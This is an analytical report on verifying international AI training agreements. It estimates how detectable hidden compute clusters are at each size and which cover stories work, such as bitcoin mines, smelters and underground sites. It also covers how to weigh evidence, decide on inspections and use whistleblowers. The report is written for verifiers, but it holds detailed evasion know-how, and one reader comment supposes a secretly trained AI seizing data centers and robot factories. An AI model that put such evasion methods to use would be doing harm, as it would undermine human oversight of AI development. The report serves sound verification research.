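Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size at which each way of enforcing an agreement stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point. They examine sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which draw about 1 kW each. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated how many data centers the world had at various sizes, which indicates how many similar sites a verifier would have to sort through.

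| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Whole yards of towers, chillers or dry coolers | Power stations, heavy industry | 110–225 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1,325–30,000 |
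| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Shops and offices | 10,000–30,000 |

CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has a site near the top of this range in Chester, Virginia. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists it at 88,000 H100-equivalents, 82 MW of IT power and a cost of $3.1 billion. Satellite images show spinning fans on one building's cooling towers and land cleared for another building.

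A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off a lot of heat for the size of its building. The servers fit in about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite US figures that 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a small building would therefore stand out.

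This argument is weaker against a state that chooses its building with care. If it put the same servers in a disused factory of 20,000 square metres, they would be in the group of buildings where cooling towers are common. Some operators also avoid visible cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the New Carlisle campus has no external cooling equipment, even though it holds 818,000 H100-equivalents. That campus is conspicuous because of its size, but a 10 MW building of the same design might not attract attention.

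A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, the long boxes found on the roofs of hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with two to six cooling units, and 43% of US commercial buildings have similar packaged air conditioning.

Electricity records also become less useful as clusters shrink. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and bitcoin mines have steady loads too. A steady 1 MW load could be a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. At 100 kW, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. An operator can also generate its own power, which may attract less notice as more data centers do so for ordinary reasons.

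Other detection methods help little. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors only if somebody has already placed them near the site. Tapping the site's internet connection would reveal little, because the heavy traffic from training stays inside the site. A small site also employs fewer people who might reveal its purpose.

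Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers can find most unhidden sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) or more, and that detection falls off sharply below that size. They rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective against a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective against one of 10,000. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does, because a tracked chip is on record however small the building that houses it.

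Finding a data center also doesn't reveal what it is used for. Pilz and Heim put a typical new data center at about 20 MW, enough for 16,000 H100s, so a cluster at the 10 MW limit would be about half that size. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think AI data centers are unlikely to be distinguishable from other data centers in satellite images and may be mistaken for industrial buildings.

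The list of candidates for a single state might still be manageable. Pilz and Heim thought that roughly 20% of data centers were in China. If the same share held for large ones, China would have had about 70 to 265 above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. However, the data mostly covered the United States and Europe, and the industry has grown a great deal since the estimates were made in July 2023.

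### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW limit comes from one program, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which is designed to recognise data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

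Four misses are very few, since a program that finds half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were ten, a program that finds 90% of large sites would find all ten about a third of the time.

The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the software's real limit could be anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is a round number near the top of it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that better software, sharper images or an intelligence agency's analysts might lower the limit.

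They also don't give the false alarm rate, which matters when searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, searching a million industrial and commercial buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

No operator in the sample was trying to fool the software. A data center with rows of generators beside it is easier to spot than the same servers in an old steelworks, and a bitcoin mine might count as a data center whether it was real or a cover for AI training. The test supports the claim that software can spot ordinary data centers of moderate size, but it provides no evidence about disguised ones.

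In practice, sites larger than the classifier's limit may also go unnoticed. Epoch AI warns that its database of data centers may lack many sites under 100 MW, ten times that limit. Its researchers mostly find sites through news, permits and company announcements, then confirm them in overhead images, so they usually need a reason to look at a particular town first.

### How long each size would need

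The time a cluster needs to complete a training run is:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Assume that training achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. For 10,000 H100s and a run of 10^26 FLOP:

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
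|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

These times may be too long. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and that would halve every entry in the table. But the table covers only the final run, and developers also use computing time for experiments and failed runs.

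A cluster of 10,000 H100s could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) in about two months and that of GPT-5, released in 2025, in about six. Companies seldom publish figures for newer models, but New Carlisle, one of the largest sites, could perform 10^27 FLOP in 18 days if the whole campus worked on one 8-bit run at 40% utilisation. A state with one hidden 10 MW site could build a model on the scale of 2025's best, but would probably fall well behind companies that use sites a hundred times larger.

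Disguising the electricity load would slow training further. The one effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested raised the compute needed by 93 to 267% in small-scale training. With that overhead, a model that normally needed 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s one and a half to three years to train.

### What proposed agreements would allow

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the rule the verifier is enforcing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban it above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both ban it above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. Both would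 also limit the speed of a cluster, which the table converts into H100s.

| Proposal | Training ban | H100s needed to break it within a year | Power | Rules on cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.08 MW | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.8 MW | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
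| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 80 MW | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

To break a 10^27 FLOP limit within a year, a state would need a site so large that satellites should easily detect it, so it would need a cover story. Breaking a 10^26 limit would take 8,000 H100s, which is close to the smallest cluster that could be detected. For a 10^24 limit, a container behind a warehouse would be enough.

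MIRI's draft agreement therefore can't depend on finding buildings. A group of 16 H100s, the largest it allows outside monitored sites, would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, the threshold for monitoring. The draft also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. A hundred H100s could reach that in a month. To enforce these rules, the parties would have to know where the chips went after they left the factory.

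A stricter limit is harder to verify but leaves less room for dangerous models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, and because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

### What moves the line

More efficient chips let a site do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At today's ratio, 10 MW there would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents, and at the projected ratio about 22,900. Those 22,900 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days using 8-bit numbers. At Huawei's Horinger campus, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A verifier who assumes 1 kW per H100-equivalent will underestimate the computing capacity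 of a site with the newest chips.

Better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both models came out in 2025 and are more capable than GPT-4, which took four to five times as much compute. A thousand H100s could repeat either run in four or five months.

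If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years, and the site that could train it within a year would shrink from 8 MW to 0.8 MW. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit to cover the same abilities. MIRI's draft would restrict research on AI algorithms to slow this decline, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody has yet worked out how much such bans would help. Research needs fewer chips than training, so a ban on it would also be hard to enforce.

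Several small sites can also train a model together, now that training can run over slow links. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s could replace one site of 10,000, with some loss of efficiency, and each would draw only as much power as a large hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training over slow links can use consumer graphics cards, which most proposals don't track.

Splitting the work among more sites gives others more chances to discover it. In Rahman's simulation, reaching 10^25 FLOP took 34 small groups of chips. If each group independently had a 5% chance of discovery during the run, the chance of at least one being found would be 83% (1 − 0.95^34). MIRI argues that inspectors at one site might then find evidence that leads to the rest. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and checks on the custody of chips to keep working when a developer uses many small clusters, since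 a very dispersed network would need many accomplices. A state could reduce the risk by putting all the sites on military bases with the same trusted staff.

### The size at which each cover story works

Shrinking the site helps some cover stories much more than others. The sizes below are rough judgements based on what each claimed activity normally looks like.

| Cover story | Size at which it stops being absurd |
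|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Up to about 500 MW, and cheap to support below 10 MW |
| Ordinary cloud region | Any size, if the hidden work stays within about a tenth of the chips |
| Aluminium smelter | About 60 MW or less, inside a working 500 MW plant |
| Steelworks or foundry | About 100 MW with heavy freight, or 1 MW with a few lorries a day |
| Electrolysis plant | About 10 MW |
| Underground military site | About 10 MW |
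| Underwater site | One or two MW |
| Hospital, warehouse or university building | 1 MW or less |

Real bitcoin mines range from single containers to 500 MW, so size alone seldom rules out the claim that a site is a mine. But a smaller mine is cheaper to fake. A 10 MW mine should produce about 0.59 EH/s, and renting that much hashrate would cost the state roughly $23,000 a month, net of the bitcoin earned. The rental orders would also be a tenth the size of those for a 100 MW mine, and so less likely to attract notice.

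A state could hide more training in a larger cloud region. If a verifier can explain 90% of the chip-hours in a region of 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 10% equals the work of 10,000 H100s, enough to match GPT-4's training compute in two months.

A standalone aluminium smelter is an implausible cover for a small cluster. A 10 MW smelter would make only about 6,300 tonnes a year, far too little to pay for the plant, so the cluster would have to share a site with a real smelter. Foundries, which melt and cast metal, can be small. One that used 1 MW around the clock would melt about 48 tonnes a day, and two lorries could bring the scrap.

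A 10 MW electrolysis plant would be unremarkable and would produce about 4.6 tonnes of hydrogen a day, which lorries could take away. The heat from a disguised cluster would still be evidence against the cover story, as it would at a larger site.

Underground sites become much easier to explain away at about 10 MW, which is roughly what the backup generators at Cheyenne Mountain can supply. The air needed for cooling falls to 560 cubic metres a second, about as much as one road tunnel can carry. At 1 MW, a ventilation shaft less than 3 metres across would be enough, and many car parks and railway tunnels have similar shafts.

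An underwater cluster large enough to matter would be hard to run as well as to disguise. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW, or more than 600 capsules like the 240 kW one Microsoft tested off Orkney. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cables. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs need people to reseat and clean network connections, and nobody can enter a sealed capsule. The paper considers underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than underground or industrially disguised ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would fit in about six capsules and could pass as a trial, though the trial would attract attention.

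The state can hide a cluster of 1 MW or less in almost any building. A university can truthfully say it has a computer room, and a food warehouse has a reason to have chillers. The remaining clue is the server purchase. At the price on the Shanghai customs form, 125 servers would cost $33 million, an unusual purchase for a cold-storage warehouse.

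## Combining the evidence and deciding when to inspect

A state could plausibly declare a 150 MW AI training site as a bitcoin mine, though the site would be far too big to pass as a warehouse. Most signs that would count against the claim also have innocent explanations, such as a fixed-price power contract, old machines or unusual cooling equipment. A verifier therefore needs a way to judge how strong the evidence is when several of these signs appear at one site.

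### Adding up weak signs

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean a probability of 1%.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each sign

A sign's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it at a training cluster divided by the chance of seeing it at a real bitcoin mine. A sign with a ratio of 1 doesn't help tell the two apart.

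Suppose about 112,500 H100s, enough for a 150 MW cluster, are missing after a chip count in one country. The verifier thinks there is an even chance that they are running at one of 50 large sites, so each site starts with a probability of 1%. The verifier then finds four signs at one of these sites, a supposed bitcoin mine. The percentages below are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

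| Sign | Chance at a training cluster | Chance at an honest mine | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cheating so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load stayed on through a price spike | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4% |
| Half the expected hashrate | 60% | 10% | 6 | 20% |
| Dry coolers where the owner declared fans | 60% | 20% | 3 | 42% |
| No record of buying mining machines | 80% | 10% | 8 | 85% |

The four ratios multiply to 576, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 6 to 1, or a probability of about 85%. The strongest sign alone would have raised the probability from 1% to only about 7%.

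The absence of a sign also changes the estimate. If the site had switched off during the price spike, that ratio would have been 60% ÷ 90%, or 0.67, and the final probability would have been 49%. The prior probability matters just as much, since the same four signs give 37% with a prior of 0.1% and 98% with a prior of 10%. The verifier has already used the missing chips to set the prior, so treating them as further evidence against this site would count them twice.

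### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent. In this example, an honest mine with a low hashrate must be no more likely than other honest mines to lack purchase records. Second-hand machines violate that assumption because they do less work per watt, and an owner who bought them privately may have no record from a manufacturer or customs office.

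If the two signs were independent, 1% of honest mines would show both. Suppose instead that 8% do, because four in five of the mines with a low hashrate run second-hand machines. A training cluster would show both 48% of the time (60% × 80%). The ratio for the pair is then 48% ÷ 8% = 6, whereas multiplying the separate ratios would give 6 × 8 = 48.

The total falls from 576 to 72, and the probability of cheating falls from 85% to 42%. The missing purchase records add no evidence once the verifier knows about the hashrate. The best next step is to test the innocent explanation that would account for the most signs, here by asking who sold the machines and checking some serial numbers.

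The same problem can affect reassuring evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, three technical and three based on people: whistleblower programs, national intelligence and staff interviews. But a state that can frighten its employees into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, so if nobody has come forward, uneventful interviews add little reassurance.

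One very strong sign can be better evidence than several weak ones. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power-meter test detected AI training 87% of the time after a day, even against the best disguise they tried, with false alarms at 0.1% of honest sites. That is a likelihood ratio of about 870, enough to raise the probability that a site is training AI from 1% to 90%. However, the simulations did not include bitcoin mines. If some ordinary machine with a regular cycle set off the alarm at another 1% of honest sites, the ratio would drop to about 80 and the probability to 44%.

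### False alarms

Most sites that a verifier checks will not contain a hidden training cluster. Suppose the world has 1,000 data centers of 10 MW or more, which is within the range that Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, and one of them contains a hidden cluster. A test that gives the wrong answer 2% of the time would flag about 20 of the other sites and almost certainly the one with the cluster, so a flagged site would have only about a 5% chance of containing it. Repeating the test every month would produce about 240 false alarms a year if its errors were unrelated. Checking mines, smelters and steelworks as well would add more.

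A second, independent test with the same error rate would clear nearly all the honest sites. On average, only 0.4 of them would fail both tests, and a site that failed both would have a 71% chance of being guilty. The verifier needs the second test at only about 21 sites, so it can afford an expensive one. Repeating the first test might not help, because an unusual pump that caused a false alarm would still be there next month.

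Smaller clusters make the problem much worse. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, and a state that already has the chips could probably hide each cluster of that size. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing would need about 1.5 MW three years later. Pilz and Heim's upper estimate was 30,000 data centers of 1 MW or more, and a test that errs 2% of the time would wrongly flag about 600 of them.

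### How much certainty is enough

The answer depends on what the verifier would do next. An inspection is worthwhile if:

probability of cheating > cost of an unnecessary inspection ÷ harm from a missed violation

If missing a cluster would be 50 times as bad as inspecting an honest site, the verifier should inspect at any probability above 2%. That includes the flagged sites at 5% and the supposed mine at 42%. Imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement should require far more certainty, which the verifier would normally get from the inspection.

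Baker and colleagues note that if a host refuses to let inspectors in, others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The verifier would then not have to prove that any training took place. A refusal would be weaker evidence at a military base, where honest states also dislike visitors.

Nuclear test ban negotiators faced a similar problem from 1958 to 1963. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell small ones from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious events in the Soviet Union. It first asked for about 20 inspections a year. New research in 1962 suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions than previously thought, and by early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,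 had offered two or three.

Seismology could not show that seven visits were enough and three too few. The Soviet government feared spying, and President Kennedy needed a treaty that the Senate would approve. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them more easily, but left underground tests legal. Kennedy argued that the treaty's risks were small compared with those of unrestricted testing. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly restrict only training runs that need sites too large to hide.

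### Whether the risk of discovery deters cheating

A verifier might not need to catch every violation. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary for someone who cheats only if they expect to get away with it. Such a state should comply if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If being caught would cost a state five times what it hoped to gain, a 20% chance of detection would be enough.

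MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how to apply this to random checks of the work reported at declared data centers. The operator must commit to its records before the verifier picks a sample. In a post about the design, Naci argues that a covert adversary is much easier to defend against because sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating. If an operator had falsified 1% of its records, checking 300 at random would expose it 95% of the time.

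One reader who replied to Naci was sceptical of the claim. It is weakest where detection produces only a suspicion. Suppose a verifier's tests flag half of all disguised sites, but other governments act on only a quarter of the flags. The chance of punishment is then 12.5%, below the 20% that the example needs. If governments acted on every flag, they would also punish honest states, which would have less reason to comply. What deters cheating is the difference:

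(chance of punishment if cheating − chance of punishment if honest) × cost > gain

Inspections increase this difference because they turn some flags into proof and clear the sites that are what their operators say they are. Inspections cannot help if a government believes that winning a race to advanced AI would benefit it more than any sanction could harm it.

### The hidden project in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, the research group known for the forecast *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate how much a state could hide. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligent AI from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the case for verifying the deal, about 99% of the relevant computing capacity would be in large data centers that states could declare, and monitoring hardware would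 add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new one.

A supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* models a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is about 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 1.5 million, before any allowance for later detection.

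The model separates detection while the state is collecting chips from detection once the hidden site is running. In the scenario, China builds its secret project under a hydroelectric dam. The plan's designers think verifiers would very likely find a project of that size eventually, but are less sure they would find it without new tools. The designers want to speed up work on lie detectors and on ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data.

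Even an undetected project would be slow. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make AI progress six times slower during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. The scenario gives the hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a two-hundredth of the 100 million or so that others use for AI research. If the same relationship held at that scale, the hidden project would be about 60 times slower than an unrestricted project with the larger share, and would need five years to do what that project could do in a month. Its disadvantage against the declared projects would be smaller, because the deal would slow them too.

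The plan's estimate of the share of chips that escapes may be too low. Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 comes to about 1.4% to 8% of the world's total at the time, and the bottom of that range matches the top of the plan's. Smugglers had several years and faced weak enforcement, whereas the plan assumes a single year of preparation and competent enforcement, so both estimates can be right only if enforcement improves a great deal.

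One reader of the scenario also objected that researchers might discover a much more efficient way to train AI, which would let a hidden project succeed with modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that its plan does try to slow such research. It prefers to let declared projects grow by adding chips rather than by improving algorithms, because new algorithms, unlike chips, would spread to a hidden project.

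Another reader thought Plan A would be more vulnerable than an agreement to dismantle the factories that make AI chips. The reader argued that under Plan A, a secretly trained AI could take over large existing data centers and robot factories. Without new chips, a hidden project's hardware would mostly wear out in about five years. The reader also thought spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding a hidden project under the dismantling plan. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in a world full of legal ones but might matter a lot in a world without them.

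Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. Friedman notes that the scenario's authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The AI Futures Project also says that its team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

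### What inspectors would look for first

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, a host could have about five days between the announcement of a challenge inspection and the inspectors' entry. Inspectors should therefore start with whatever the host could not remove or fake in that time.

| Cover story | First check | What would clear the site |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Buildings chosen at random, including their cables and cooling pipes | Mining machines that account for the power and the hashrate |
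| Smelter | Direct current into each potline, and the cells themselves | Molten metal in the cells of every line that draws power |
| Electrolysis plant | Hydrogen flow at the outlet | About 1 kg for every 50 to 55 kWh |
| Steelworks | One complete batch in the furnace | A site load that follows the batch |
| Cloud region | Number of AI chips in every hall, then the jobs running on them | A matching count, and jobs that give the same results when repeated |
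| Underground site | Incoming power cables, followed to the equipment they supply | Equipment other than AI servers that uses the power |
| Underwater site | Power at the point where the cables come ashore, and one capsule chosen at random | Chips and power that match the declaration |

A smelter is the hardest of these to fake at short notice, because frozen cells can take months to restart. A mine is easier, because the 43,000 machines for a 150 MW mine would weigh only about 650 tonnes, and a state that had stored them nearby could install many before the inspectors arrived. It would have more trouble removing the liquid-cooling pipes, the heavy power connections for AI racks and the overhead fibre trays.

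An inspection of a cloud region should begin with the chip count because the operator can stop a forbidden job in seconds. Inspectors would then need records the operator committed to before it knew about the visit.

### What insiders add

An insider can tell inspectors which hall to open. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest whistleblower programs and other incentives to complement technical detection of hidden sites. Baker and colleagues propose programs that would cover a narrow set of violations and let employees report privately.

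If 500 people knew what a disguised site was for, and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 39% in one year and 78% over three years. With 50 people, it would be 5% in one year. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a state would choose people it trusted, watch them and threaten their families. A project staffed from one security service might have no informers, or several after a single political quarrel.

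Reports can also be false. A dismissed employee may want revenge, a rival government may want to see inside a competitor's data center, and rewards attract dishonest informers as well as honest ones. If each year 1% of honest sites drew a false report and 39% of disguised sites drew a true one, a report would have a likelihood ratio of 39. It would raise the probability that a site is disguised from 1% to 28%, enough to justify an inspection by the 2% standard but far too little for an accusation.

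A report is more valuable when it includes details the verifier can check. An employee at a supposed mine might know which week the AI servers arrived, which company installed the fibre, and which building the mining staff were not allowed to enter. The verifier could check the date against old satellite images and the installer's name against purchase records, then ask to see that building first.
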